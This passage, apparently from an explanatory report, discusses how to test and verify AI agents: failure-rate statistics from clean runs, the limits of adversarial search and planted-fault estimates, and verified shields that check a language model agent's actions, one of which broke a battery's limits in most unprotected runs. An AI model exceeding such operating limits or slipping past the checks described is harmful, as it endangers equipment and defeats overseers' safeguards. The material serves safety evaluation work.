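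The same calculation could help test decision quality. Its inner part gives the fastest safe progress available at each moment, which a tester could compare with the robot's actual progress. If the robot could safely approach the goal at 0.5 metres per second but moves at 0.1, it may be too cautious. However, a shortfall at one moment does not prove a bad decision, because a robot sometimes has to move away from its goal to get around an obstacle.

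### What an unsuccessful search shows

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent runs without a failure, under conditions drawn from those it will meet in use. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of doing this. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n clean runs is about 3/n, so showing that failures occur less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 clean runs.

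The calculation applies to a single version of the agent. Suppose developers repair an agent ten times without improving its failure rate of 1%, and test each new version on 300 fresh runs. The chance that at least one version passes without a failure is about 40%. If they report only that version's result, the 95% figure is misleading.

An adversarial search that finds no failures does not put an upper limit on the real failure rate, because its runs are neither independent nor typical of real conditions. Suppose a robot fails on 5% of real trips, always when someone approaches from the left. A search that starts with a person on the right and makes small changes could spend 300 runs there and find nothing. The chance that 300 independent real trips would all miss the fault is about one in five million.

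A tester can learn more from an unsuccessful search in several ways. If the search checked every case in a model, it proves that the model contains no failure of the kind sought. If the tester knows how likely each run is in real use, they may be able to weight the results and estimate the failure rate, as Uesato and colleagues did. The tester can also plant faults and measure how many the search finds. If it finds 90% of them, and the tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has a similar fault, then finding nothing else lowers that chance to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. This estimate holds only if a real fault would be as easy to find as the planted ones, and KataGo's ring weakness shows that ordinary play can fail badly to expose a real fault.

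### Relying on proofs or on tests

The main argument for proofs is that a proof covers every case in its model, including rare failures. Random testing needs about three million clean runs to show that an agent fails less than once in a million runs, and even a strong adversary may get stuck before it finds the fault.

A proof relies on a model that may be wrong, and it covers only the properties someone thought to write down. Network size is another obstacle. The largest policies that Vinzent and colleagues tested in 2022 had 128 hidden neurons, while language models have billions of parameters. One way around this is to check the agent's actions instead of verifying its network. Zhou and colleagues' system did this for a 12-billion-parameter language model that broke the battery's limits in 98% of unprotected runs. Checking actions requires a program that can predict their effects. Such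 a program exists for a battery, but would be much harder to write for an agent that sends emails or negotiates with people.

Tests are useful because they can run the actual system, whatever its size, and measure how well it decides. Better decisions can also make an agent safer, as when retraining on Delta's findings reduced safety failures. But the remaining failures may still be too many, and the retrained two-legged robot still failed from some starting states. To rule out a particular failure, a developer would have to prove that it cannot happen, or put a verified shield around the robot and then test how much the shield slows its walking.
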